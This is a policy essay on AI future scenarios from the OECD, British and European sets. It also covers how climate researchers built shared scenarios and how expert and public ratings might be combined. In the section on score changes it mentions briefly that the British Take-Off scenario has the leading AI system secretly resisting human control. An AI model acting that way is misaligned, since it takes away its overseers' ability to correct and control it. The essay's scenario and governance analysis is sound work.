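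They described the results on nine scales of ability: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (checking one's own reasoning) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; physical manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best AI systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Longest software task it completes half the time | Scores | Variants |
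|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Much like 2025 | 4 hours | 2 to 3 | AI as a Narrow Tool; Simple AI Agents |
| Progress Slows | A useful assistant on clearly defined tasks | 2 days | 2 to 4 | Simple Robots; Socially-Limited AI |
| Progress Continues | Does many professional tasks with little supervision | 24 days | 3 to 4 | Forgetful AI; Digital-Only AI |
| Progress Accelerates | Matches or beats people at mental work | Over a month | 4 to 5 | Artificial General Intelligence; Superintelligence |

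The days in the table are full 24-hour days of human labour, so 24 days is 576 hours, or more than three months of full-time work.

The main scenarios assume that AI's abilities keep improving at their present relative speeds, while the variants drop that assumption. In Forgetful AI, for instance, progress on memory falls behind, which also holds back problem solving and social skills. The general intelligence variant scores 5 on every scale. Superintelligence scores above 5 on seven of them and stays at human level on the two that involve physical work.

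The scenarios' task lengths start from the 137-minute software tasks that the best AI could complete in 2025, a length that had been doubling about every seven months. Progress Stalls allows one more doubling, and Progress Continues keeps the seven-month pace. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the previous one, and in Progress Accelerates, each takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

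Under that last rule, doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67 and so on, so they add up to no more than 70 months, however many there are. Taken literally, the rule gives tasks of unlimited length by about 2031. The authors stop at one month because they think the measure is not very informative beyond that point. They also call the 10 percent figure "relatively arbitrary", and the scenario's 2030 date depends on it. With 30 percent, the scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3 percent in 2034.

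The evidence stops in October 2025, and the numbers were soon out of date. For February 2026, the month of publication, all four rules give a software task length of less than five hours, but METR measured about 12. That measurement is uncertain and covers well-defined software tasks, so it is weak evidence about social skills or robots. AI progress could still stall, but it would have to stall well above the level in Progress Stalls. British officials handled this better in June by writing a slow scenario in which AI systems still become much more capable than today's and write nearly all code by 2030.

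### The British and European sets

The Government Office for Science scores each of its scenarios from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. A high score for access means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a high score for job losses means that AI mostly replaces workers.

| 2026 scenario (closest 2023 version) | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
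|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (AI Disappoints) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier (AI "Wild West") | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off (Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The pairs of scenarios with equal capability are the most useful part of the set. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have equally capable AI, but in Open Frontier powerful open models give criminals and hostile states the advantage over defenders. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both have AI that could do most remote jobs. In the first, laws, customs and scarce computing power keep people involved, and unemployment stays stable. In the second, firms replace staff quickly, profits flow abroad and unemployment reaches recession levels. The OECD's scenarios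 vary only AI's abilities, so they can't show a minister how outcomes could differ at the same level of capability.

The first British set, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), deliberately left out any mostly favourable future. GO-Science wanted to give policymakers problems to solve, so it assumed no new British policy. The Augmented Growth scenario came later, to balance the risks with opportunities.

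Some scores also changed to fit rewritten stories. Knife's Edge had a safety score of 4, and its successor Take-Off has a security score of 1, because the leading AI system now secretly works to resist human control. The scores summarise each story and are not measurements. They also need checking, since an annex in the 2026 report gives Slow Burn's access score as 2, while the scenario itself gives 3. The OECD paper also gives one task length as 217 minutes in the text and 137 in a table. The correct figure is 137 minutes, or 2 hours 17 minutes.

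The British set has a more serious gap. Its only scenario with a capability score of 5 has the lowest possible security and cooperation scores. Governments using this set to decide which futures they want would have to reject very capable AI, because the set includes no scenario in which it stays under control. Governments should be able to make that choice themselves, even if some might still reject very capable AI.

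The European set comes closer to filling the gap. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios, Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident slows development. In one ending, "Licensed Utopia", AI research then becomes steadily more automated under control, while in the other, "Unstable Pause", competition resumes. Plateau ends either with cheap, widely shared AI or with a wave of automated hacking. The paired endings suit a body that has to help governments choose, because they show how the same starting point can lead to a good or a bad result.

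CFG's staff worked from nine uncertainties, but CFG sorts the finished scenarios by two: how fast AI improves and whether one actor dominates. A busy minister will probably not remember more than that. The staff wrote each scenario year by year, and some share the same opening until an event separates them. They then added estimates of the size of the largest training run and of how much AI research AI could do. The largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off, and the growth slows in every scenario.

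Outside review changed the substance of the think tank's scenarios. Its staff had assumed that a state-backed AI race would lead to open conflict, but some outside experts expected a long, tense standoff, so the staff kept both as endings of the Arms Race scenario. The think tank excluded people with direct industry ties from its group of about 20 reviewers. None of the OECD's nine interviewees came from a company either, and none was based in China or Africa.

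The three sets are less independent than they look. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge both contributed to the think tank's review and later reviewed the 2026 British scenarios. Agreement among the sets may partly reflect a small circle of mostly Western experts who read one another's drafts. An international body could add most by recruiting reviewers from outside that circle.

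### How climate researchers share one set

Climate researchers developed a common set of scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which describe five ways societies might develop up to 2100. They began with what users would need to know, which was what kind of world would make it hard to cut emissions and what kind would make it hard to adapt to a warmer climate. Both are easy in a cooperative, sustainable world and hard in a world of hostile regional blocs. A very unequal world can cut emissions, but its poor remain exposed to climate change. A rich world that runs on fossil fuels can afford to adapt but struggles to cut emissions. The fifth pathway is in the middle on both.

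Researchers first wrote these accounts in words. Demographers and economists, including teams at the OECD and the Austrian research institute IIASA, then projected population, education and income for each country. Finally, six groups used computer models of energy, land and the economy to calculate the emissions. They published the main results in 2017 and put the data in a free online database.

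The basic pathways leave out new climate policy. Researchers add it separately to find out what it would take to limit warming to a given level under each pathway. British officials similarly leave out British policy so that departments can test their own. But an international body would lose most of its subject if it left out the policies of all its members. It could instead write each scenario without new international agreements and then add one, such as a limit on the largest training runs, to see what changes.

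The IPCC last commissioned its own emissions scenarios for a report in 2000. In 2006 it decided to let researchers develop the next set, and to encourage and assess their work. This meant it did not have to judge its own scenarios when it assessed the research. Scenarios that belong to researchers also don't go through the line-by-line approval that IPCC summaries do. Both are reasons to have an independent team write the scenarios.

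The climate method took eleven years, though, from the IPCC's decision to the main publication in 2017. Climate researchers also had established models to build on, and AI has no real equivalent. A scenario body would have to start with written accounts and a few numbers, and add models as researchers build them.

Climate researchers also missed AI, which shows how a shared set of scenarios can leave a whole field with the same blind spot. In 2024 Amy Luers of Microsoft and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that existing climate scenarios did not account for AI, and called for new ones showing how it could raise or lower emissions. Adding the electricity that data centres use would be fairly easy, but accounting for AI's effect on economic growth would be harder. Even in the richest pathway, the world economy grows by only about 3 percent a year on average to 2100, so none of the five pathways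 describes a world in which AI makes research and production many times faster.

### One story in detail

The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* reached Vice President Vance, describes one future in great detail instead of outlining several. In *AI 2027*, AI far exceeds human ability by late 2027. Its successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a normative scenario, which the project presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

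The main advantage of this much detail is that it makes a story easy to criticise. One reader of *Plan A* objected that limits on giant data centres would not help if researchers could still publish a much more efficient algorithm. Another replied that the plan does try to slow progress in algorithms. The first answered that it still lets researchers share new ideas, which he thought was the most important thing to stop. Nobody could have this argument about Progress Slows, because the OECD's account leaves open what caused the slowdown.

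Dates also let readers see when a scenario's writers change their minds. Between the two stories, the date for superintelligence without government action moved from 2027 to 2030. Readers might not notice such a change in a vaguer scenario.

In the same discussion, a reader asked why Plan S, a short alternative that aims for a longer delay, left out enhancing human intelligence. One author replied that enhancement seemed less important to him than to others, because enhanced people might build superintelligence faster and a large rise in the whole population's intelligence would take at least 40 years or so. The reader expected most enhanced people to be wiser about whether to build superintelligence at all. A scenario body could turn this disagreement into two scenarios, since governments deciding whether to fund enhancement would need to consider both.

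A single story about the future can be unlikely even when every step in it is likely. Suppose a story needs five things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With 20 steps at 90 percent each, it is about 12 percent. People who write such stories usually know this, but readers may not.

Readers can find a story more believable as it gets longer. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

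Single stories would pose another problem for an international body, because they have to specify who does wrong. A committee of 40 people from many countries would struggle to agree on which government cheats on a treaty, or whose laboratory loses control of its AI. The body could publish broad scenarios under its own name and pay outside writers for a detailed story set in each one, published under the writers' names. The writers would find gaps in the broad scenarios, and no government would have to approve the stories.

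### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

None of the three teams attached probabilities to its scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues thought the evidence too uncertain, British officials ruled likelihoods out of scope, and the Centre for Future Generations considered them but left them out because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously.

There is also a technical reason. Percentages add up to 100 only if the outcomes exclude one another and cover everything that could happen. The British scenarios can blend into one another, and the OECD paper notes that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stall, which would not clearly fit any one of its scenarios.

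Climate scientists disagreed a generation ago about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. After the IPCC published its 2000 scenarios without them, the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued that policymakers would make up their own, with less knowledge than the scenario writers had. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that probabilities suit natural systems better than futures that depend on human choices. They were right that such futures are different, and the chance of an AI arms race does depend on what a scenario's readers do next. But Schneider was right about the users. Many researchers later treated the highest-emissions pathway as "business as usual", although it assumed a huge expansion of coal burning that now looks very unlikely.

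The same thing has started to happen with AI. Britain's health department adapted the government's scenarios and kept only the three in which AI becomes very capable. Its officials explained that they were asking how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. In practice, they gave the two slower scenarios no weight without having to defend a probability.

The OECD paper also implies likelihoods without stating them. The experts consulted for it expected outcomes by 2030 that matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, though they thought a much wider range plausible. An official who reads this will sensibly give these two middle scenarios more weight, but will have to guess how much more, and the guess will differ from one ministry to the next.

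Sarma and colleagues' advice to feed forecasts into scenarios suggests a compromise. The body could ask forecasters for the probabilities of measurable events without assigning any to the scenarios themselves. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that the longest software task AI can complete in half of its attempts in mid-2030 will be under two days, between two and 24 days, or longer. Exactly one of these outcomes will occur, and each fits some scenarios better than others. Governments would also find it harder to dispute the length of a software task than the probability of a scenario called "Take-Off".

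The staff should publish the spread of forecasts as well as the middle one, because an average of 55 percent can come from half the experts saying 80 and the other half 30. They should also ask each question twice, once assuming a US-China agreement to limit AI training and once assuming none. This would meet part of Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection, since comparing the answers would show how much the experts think governments' choices matter.

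Officials may still ignore unlikely scenarios. A 5 percent chance of losing control of AI systems that run power grids deserves far more preparation than a 50 percent chance of a modest fall in office jobs, but a table of percentages makes it look a tenth as important. The staff should list the likely damage beside each probability and ask ministries every year which scenarios they used. If most ministries have stopped using the unlikely but dangerous ones, the percentages are doing more harm than good.

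## Sorting futures by asking experts and the public

Once the scenarios exist, governments must decide which futures they want. They can judge each scenario against agreed values or ask people. The OECD's expert group on AI futures asked its own members in 2023, and British officials showed their first set of AI scenarios to members of the public. Pollsters have since questioned tens of thousands of people about AI, though rarely about whole scenarios.

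### How the OECD's experts rated 131 items

OECD staff drafted a list of things that might matter, drawing on their own research and earlier meetings, and the group's members commented on it. The final list had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. From August 2023 the members, a mix of academics, officials, company staff and campaigners, scored every item from 0 to 10 on two scales, according to the OECD's summary of the group's second meeting.

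The first scale was importance. Members rated how important it was for governments to focus on the item, considering both the size of its effects and their probability. A score of 4 meant a somewhat important issue, 8 one of the most important for governments, and 10 the most important of all. The second scale was actionability. Members rated how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years, assuming the political will existed. A 0 meant that governments had no meaningful way to act even together, and a 10 meant that they could almost certainly deal with the problem by themselves.

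Hamish Hobbs, who later led the OECD's work on its four AI scenarios, presented the next step. Staff took the top 20 percent of items by importance, about 26 of the 131, and kept those that were also in the top half of the actionability scale. From these they drew six desirable and six undesirable futures. The table below shortens both lists and matches them by meaning, which the OECD's own table does only in part.

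| Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|
| Controlled training and use of high-risk models | No governance of high-risk models |
| Strong technical tools for safe and ethical AI | No such tools |
| International cooperation on safe and ethical AI | Countries compete, cut corners on safety and can't agree on rules |
| Widely shared benefits | Benefits go to a select few |
| Controls that prevent excessive concentrations of power | AI concentrates power in harmful ways |
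| An empowered public with strong democratic oversight | (no match) |
| (no match) | Malicious people frequently misuse AI |

The main weakness of the lists is that they name conditions nearly everyone would choose over those in the right-hand column, but leave out the trade-offs between them. According to the OECD, some experts at the group's first meeting praised open-source models as a way to stop companies locking up the technology, while others warned about misuse and accidents. Tighter control of high-risk models could therefore leave more power with a few companies, so a government may have to accept less of the outcome in the table's first row to get the one in the fifth.

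The importance scale also combines two judgements, how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. One member might see a 2 percent chance that people lose control of AI and think it would be the end of everything. Another might put the chance at 60 percent and think the damage would be manageable. Both could give the item a 6, and the staff would record agreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi survey of 272 experts, about five times as many people as the OECD's group had when it started. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers asked how severe each risk could become, who was most vulnerable to it and who was most responsible for dealing with it. Those are better questions for a scenario body, but the survey covered only risks, so it can't help anyone choose between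 good futures.

The actionability filter is a poor way to decide which futures to avoid, because a terrible future can be hard to prevent, though the filter makes sense for planning next year's work. "Like-minded countries" is also the wrong group for a body that hopes to include both China and the United States. Such a body would need to know what all its members could do together, and how much less they could do if one of the two stayed out.

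### What the members criticised, and what came of the lists

The members spotted some of these problems themselves and asked the staff to make clear that a low actionability score meant something was hard to do, not that it was a low priority. The staff later changed the label for items that scored low on both scales from "not worth it" to "not high priority".

Other members said that the survey was too long for a wider audience, and that it measured the impact of AI but included little about its speed, although societies cope better with slow change. Some thought people favoured ideas they already knew, such as "AI safety", which might explain why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits. They suggested that the OECD offer a handful of visions of the future to help people think beyond familiar ideas. This is probably the most useful criticism for a founder, because members had scored one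 risk or one policy at a time, and nobody had asked them whether they would want to live in a world with a particular mixture of them.

The staff planned to turn the lists into scenarios for the group's next meeting, on 9 November 2023, and use them to find policies that would lead towards the good futures and away from the harmful ones. According to the OECD's *AI Futures* page, members explored possible benefits and risks at that meeting and discussed how policymakers could start to shape them now. The plan therefore treated the sorting as settled and moved straight to policy. Francesca Rossi, a co-chair of the group, described the scenario work in the same way in June 2024, in the OECD's summary of the fifth meeting.

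An OECD (2025) meeting summary describes the group's scenarios as a key input to the October 2024 meeting of the Global Strategy Group, where OECD countries discussed the future of global AI governance. Some non-member countries and representatives of business and trade unions joined for the first part, according to the OECD (2024). The four scenarios for that meeting differed in whether global AI governance gave priority to safety and responsibility, and whether it gave priority to inclusion and access. In the ideal scenario it did both, and in the worst case it achieved neither. The OECD (2024) called the other two "suboptimal" because each put one aim ahead of the other.

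Governments differ mainly over those two middle scenarios. A country that fears an attack with an AI-designed virus may accept a world in which a few companies keep the strongest models to themselves. A country with no AI industry and few computers may see that world as a new form of dependence and prefer wide access with weaker safeguards. A meeting that ranked these two scenarios, with reasons, would give a scenario body useful material, while the best and worst cases can be ranked without a meeting.

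The group's main publication was the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published in November 2024. By then the staff had revised the list to 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and they published the top ten of each. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* lists benefits such as faster scientific breakthroughs, better jobs and less poverty. The risks include cyberattacks, misaligned systems and races between competitors, and the policies include liability rules and bans on certain uses. Inequality appears twice, because AI could reduce it or make it worse. These lists can help a ministry decide what to work on. But after more than a year of work, the OECD still hadn't published which futures its members would choose when they couldn't have everything.

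### What 32 British people preferred

GO-Science came closer to asking that question in the British exercise. It commissioned the research company Thinks to bring together 32 people in three places, with varied backgrounds and opinions of AI, for two workshops each. At the first, held in person, participants discussed the relative importance of four factors: safety (how likely a system is to make mistakes or be misused), capability, how widely people use AI, and constraints such as laws. They then discussed the opportunities, risks and plausibility of each of the five scenarios of the time, and returned to the four factors. At the second, held online, they checked the researchers' summary of the first and discussed who should do what.

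Participants agreed that safety measures should come before gains in capability, and they saw constraints mainly as a way to achieve safety. They preferred the AI Disappoints scenario, in which progress is slow and investors lose interest. One participant found the other scenarios gloomier and described this one as "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

But officials had scored the safety of AI Disappoints as 4 out of 5 and had given a 5 to AI Disrupts the Workforce, in which firms replace many of their staff. People who had just put safety first still preferred AI Disappoints, probably because they expected to keep their jobs in it. Jobs were not among the four factors. A body that asked people only to rank factors such as safety and capability could therefore misjudge which future they would choose.

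The five 2023 scenarios that participants chose among also didn't include a mostly good future. Facilitators reminded them of this throughout, but they still found risks much easier to imagine than opportunities. GO-Science attributes this partly to its own scenarios, although participants had expressed more worry than excitement before seeing them. Some wanted AI to develop slowly, with safety first, and become more capable later, which didn't closely match any of the five scenarios.

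Thirty-two people are too few to represent a country, so their reasons are more useful than their totals, and the officials didn't claim otherwise. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) ran the exercise faster and on a smaller scale than it wanted, and the experts it consulted agreed that Britain needed large-scale public deliberation. When GO-Science rewrote the evidence for its 2026 scenarios, it relied on desk research, expert workshops and peer review. The new set also has a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth. Showing that set to a larger group would reveal whether people prefer slow progress in general or only preferred it to the fast futures they were shown in 2023.

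Two other British projects suggest how to widen the discussion. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, held discussions in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton about what "public good" means to people there. It believes this was the first study of how place and community affect people's expectations of AI. In research on AI skills published by the UK government, members of the public helped develop draft scenarios, which researchers then tested with employers and other interested groups. Members of the public expected AI tools to become easier to use, while a review of the evidence had suggested that people might need to update their digital skills every three years. Officials writing scenarios alone might have missed this difference in expectations.

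### What larger polls have asked

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute made an early, ambitious attempt to ask the public about long-term futures. It put a questionnaire online to accompany *Life 3.0*, a book by its co-founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, that describes twelve possible outcomes of superintelligence. In one, an AI does little except prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence, and in another an AI keeps some humans alive much as people keep animals in zoos. The questionnaire covered whether people wanted superintelligence at all, whether humans or machines should be in control, and whether machines should be conscious. Thousands of people replied, but they had found the website themselves and were probably much more interested in AI than most people. The totals are therefore weak evidence of what any country wants, though the questions are still worth asking.

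Recent international surveys have proper samples but vaguer questions. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about AI's growing role in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent felt both equally. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were mainly concerned, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. An international body that sampled mostly North Americans would therefore overestimate how worried the world is. The poll also doesn't show whether worried people want a ban, a regulator or better pensions.

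In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. It reported that 64 percent thought nobody should develop it until scientists had proved it safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so a neutral pollster should repeat the question. The 64 percent also combines people who would eventually accept superhuman AI with people who never would, two groups that want very different futures. By contrast, the OECD's experts seemed to agree in 2023 that a full ban on advanced AI would be harmful.

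Pollsters have asked much less about cognitive enhancement. In a Pew survey of November 2021, 56 percent of American adults thought that widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would be bad for society, and 13 percent thought it would be good. None of the OECD's twelve statements mentions enhancement, although members of the group twice suggested looking at technologies that link AI with the brain. The body would have to write most of its own questions on the subject.

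A deliberative poll, a method devised by the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin, tries to find out what people would think if they knew more. Organisers survey a random sample, give everyone balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then repeat the survey. In 2023 Fishkin's group and Meta brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots. In 2025 several technology companies, including Meta, backed a similar forum on AI agents. These events show that people from different countries can deliberate about AI online, but they were about how products should behave, and the companies that make the products chose the subject. A scenario body could use the same method to ask people whether they would prefer Slow Burn or Augmented Growth, and why.

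### Unfamiliar futures and loaded questions

People who rate a future they have never thought about are partly reacting to its description, and small changes in wording can affect even experts. In late 2023, a survey asked some AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 percent. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The extra detail probably made the danger easier to picture, as it did for the forecasters whom Tversky and Kahneman tested in 1982.

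The effect will be stronger among the public, and it could distort any vote on scenarios. If writers tell one future through a nurse whose patients recover and another through statistics about growth, people will probably prefer the nurse's future. A body could check for this by writing two versions of each scenario, with the same facts but a different main character, and showing each version to half the participants. If the two groups' ratings differ a lot, readers were judging the story more than the future. The test would cost little and would also reveal bias the writers did not intend.

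One OECD expert asked for "mediocre futures", in which a few AI abilities advance dramatically and most other things stay the same. The public would find these easier to judge than superintelligence, because most of that world is already familiar. They would also fit better in a founder's set of ten-year scenarios than Tegmark's twelve outcomes, which belong with the undated long-term scenarios.

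### When experts and the public disagree

Pew put the same questions to about 1,000 AI experts and more than 5,000 ordinary Americans in 2024. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. When asked about AI's effect on how people do their jobs, 73 percent of the experts and 23 percent of the public expected it to be positive.

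Experts know more than the public about what AI can do, so governments should probably trust them more on that. But many of them earn their living from AI, and few are at risk of losing a clerical job to it. They also have no special knowledge of how much a secure job is worth compared with faster growth. The gap between experts and the public could come from different expectations, different values or both, and asking whether AI will be "positive" can't show which.

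The British workshops suggest a way to sort futures, because participants discussed how plausible each scenario was as well as what they liked and feared about it. A scenario body should ask both experts and the public how likely each scenario is and how good it would be if it happened. If both groups rated Transformation Economy equally bad but the public thought it far more likely, better information might close the gap. If experts instead rated it a much better place to live than the public did, more information would not settle the disagreement, and governments would have to decide whose view should count.

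### How to combine the ratings

The way a body combines ratings can change which future ranks first, even when the ratings stay the same. Suppose three groups of countries rate three futures from 0 to 10. In future A, companies develop AI quickly and make the first two groups rich, but the third loses its main industries. In future B, AI spreads slowly and all three groups do fairly well. In future C, an alliance led by the first group controls the strongest AI.

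| | Future A | Future B | Future C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Group 2 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Group 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 6.3 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 6 | 4 |

A has the higher average score. Choosing by average assumes that a 9 means the same thing in every group, and that large gains for two groups can make up for near-disaster in the third. It also counts the groups equally, whatever their size. If the staff averaged over people instead, A's score would fall as the third group's share of the population rose, and B would win once that share passed 37.5 percent. Whether to count countries or people is also the question in the dispute over seats on the body, so the founder should settle both together.

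The worst-off rule compares only the lowest ratings, so it picks B. It assumes that no gain for the better-off can justify a loss for whoever does worst. That is attractive when the loss might be permanent, but the rule ignores how many people gain. It would reject a future that billions of people rated highly if one small group rated it slightly below the alternative's lowest rating. It also assumes that a 1 from one group means the same as a 1 from another.

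A majority vote needs no such comparison, since each group only has to say which of two futures it prefers. A beats B by two groups to one, and beats C by the same margin. But the vote gives no weight to how strongly the third group objects. One OECD expert argued similarly in 2023 that governments should introduce AI in ways that satisfy most people and accommodate the rest afterwards, because compromises meant to please everybody take too long. That might work for a new tax system, but it would not work if the third group had lost the power to insist on help by the time anyone tried to provide it.

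Groups can also manipulate these rules by giving false ratings. The first group prefers C to B, so under the worst-off rule it could rate B as 0 instead of 6. The lowest ratings for A, B and C would then be 1, 0 and 4, and C would win. Under the average, the third group could rate B as 10 instead of 6, which would raise B's average to 7.3 and put it ahead of A. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every voting rule with three or more possible winners can be manipulated this way in some cases, unless one voter decides everything. Diplomats would quickly find these opportunities. Randomly chosen members of the public have less reason to give false ratings, which is one argument for collecting ratings from them as well as from governments.

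An advisory body can avoid the worst of the problem because it doesn't have to name a single winner. It could set a minimum, say 3 out of 10, and mark any future that a group rates below it as contested. A would be contested, and B and C would go forward with averages of 6 and 5.7. Governments would learn that no group strongly objects to B or C, and that A needs a plan for the third group before anyone could call it desirable. A government could still rate a future as 0 to get it marked as contested, but it would have to do so publicly and explain why.

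### Showing the disagreement

To avoid hiding disagreement behind averages, the OECD's staff calculated the variance of the scores for each of the 131 items, hoping that the items with the most variance would start useful debates. Variance measures how far scores are from their average, but it doesn't show which way people disagree. Ratings of 9, 9 and 1 have the same variance as ratings of 1, 1 and 9, although most people approve in the first case and most object in the second. The staff of a new body should publish how many people gave each score, broken down by region and by experts and public.

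At their first meeting, members of the OECD's group also agreed to respect diverging views and not to force a consensus. In November 2024 one of them proposed that the group publish the distribution of members' answers on disputed questions. Others suggested surveying members again later to see who had changed their minds. They also recommended the Oxford Process, in which scholars argue until they agree on a fair description of what they disagree about. That method is slow, so a body should save it for a few disputes that divide its scenarios, such as whether people could keep control of superintelligence.

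Responses to an open consultation do not represent the public's view. The OECD promised on its website to hold public consultations on its AI futures work so that anyone could contribute. One, on risk thresholds for advanced AI, attracted 45 participants, while the accompanying survey of the OECD's own expert network attracted 166. People who answer technical consultations usually know the subject already or work for an organisation with an interest in it. A body that wants to hear from a clerk in Manila or a farmer in Senegal will have to choose people at random, pay them for their time, and discuss the futures in their own languages.

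## Sorting futures by agreed criteria

Ratings of whole futures can hide differences in what people value, and better polling can't fix this. Two people may both give a future run by AI 7 out of 10, one because she expects more leisure and the other because he expects cures for diseases. They will disagree as soon as a policy serves one aim at the expense of the other. Some writers would therefore start by testing every scenario against criteria that people with different values can accept, such as whether the future could be undone.

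Climate researchers made this case in the 1990s. *The Tolerable Windows Approach* (Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, 1999) compared ways of choosing a climate policy. Researchers can work out the effects of a few emission scenarios and let governments negotiate over them, but the set may contain nothing that everyone could accept. This happened in the British workshops, where no scenario matched what some participants wanted. Alternatively, economists can measure all gains and losses on one scale of welfare and calculate the best policy. But governments would first have to agree on the money value of a human life and on how much future generations count, which the researchers thought unrealistic.

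They pointed out that governments had restricted ozone-destroying chemicals and sulphur emissions by agreeing on acceptable limits, without weighing every cost against every benefit. These examples make the method look somewhat better than it is, because governments did agree in both cases and sulphur is measurable. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether one group has too much power.

### Guardrails

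A guardrail is a limit that no acceptable future may cross. In the tolerable windows method, researchers and governments use guardrails in five steps:

1. They choose what matters, for example food supply or the stability of ocean currents.
2. They set a limit for each, beyond which the result is intolerable.
3. They work backwards to find all the emission paths that stay within the limits.
4. They discard paths that are intolerable for other reasons, such as cuts deeper than some countries could bear.
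5. They negotiate over whatever is left.

Petschel-Held and colleagues call the limits "knock-out criteria", because no advantage elsewhere can make up for crossing one. Averaged ratings offer no such protection.

The German government's advisory council on global change tried the method in 1995, starting from the principles of preserving creation and avoiding excessive costs. To preserve creation, it took the warmest global average temperature of recent geological history, about 16.1°C, and added half a degree, which gave a ceiling of 16.6°C, or 2°C above the pre-industrial level. To avoid excessive costs, it limited warming to 0.2°C per decade, which it judged would keep damage below about 5 percent of national income. Working backwards from these limits with a simple climate model, Petschel-Held and colleagues found that people could emit about 1,550 billion tonnes of carbon after 1995,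 less than half of what the world's fossil fuels contained.

The calculation separated scientific questions from political ones. A critic could dispute the climate model or the 2°C limit, and it would be clear which. Governments later wrote a limit of well below 2°C into the Paris Agreement, but global emissions still rose. Agreeing on what is intolerable is therefore useful, but it doesn't ensure action.

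Some critics object that nobody can promise to stay inside a limit when the system is so uncertain. The usual reply is to set the limit as an acceptable risk. Dutch law, for example, protects citizens against a once-a-century flood rather than every conceivable flood. *Spaces of anthropogenic CO₂ emissions compatible with climate boundaries* (Bossy, Ciais and colleagues, 2025) defines safety as the probability of staying within one or several limits on warming, ocean acidity, sea level and Arctic ice.

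The reply works, but a strict limit can leave no acceptable future at all. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), one study found that, given the assumptions in its models, even very stringent emission cuts could no longer keep the risk of shutting down a major ocean current below 2 percent. Rural 21's *How the world can develop without ruining itself* reports that an ambitious recent scenario combining climate policy with less meat and less food waste still crossed several environmental limits in 2100. Governments in this position with AI would have to rank futures by how far each went over the limit, so a scenario body should agree on that ranking rule before anyone knows which futures it will favour.

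A scenario body would also lack a model to run backwards. No equation links a licensing law in 2028 to the chance of losing control of AI in 2035, so its staff would have to rely on experts' estimates, which vary enormously. Guardrails would therefore work best for extreme futures. Most governments could agree that a 20 percent chance of human extinction is intolerable, and they could apply that rule even if most experts' estimates were imprecise.

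### Working back from a wanted future

Backcasting, the classic way of making a normative scenario, starts by choosing a desired future, whereas guardrails leave that choice open. The method grew out of energy research in the 1970s, when planners who extended past trends kept predicting that countries would need many more power stations. Amory Lovins proposed describing a desirable energy system and looking backwards from it. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method in 1982, and in *Futures under glass* (1990) he proposed it for changes over 20 to 100 years.

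Robinson's planners state their objectives, turn them into goals and limits, and describe the present system. They list the outside forces they can't control, build a scenario that reaches the goals, and study its social, economic and environmental effects. If the scenario is physically impossible or would do too much harm, they revise it.

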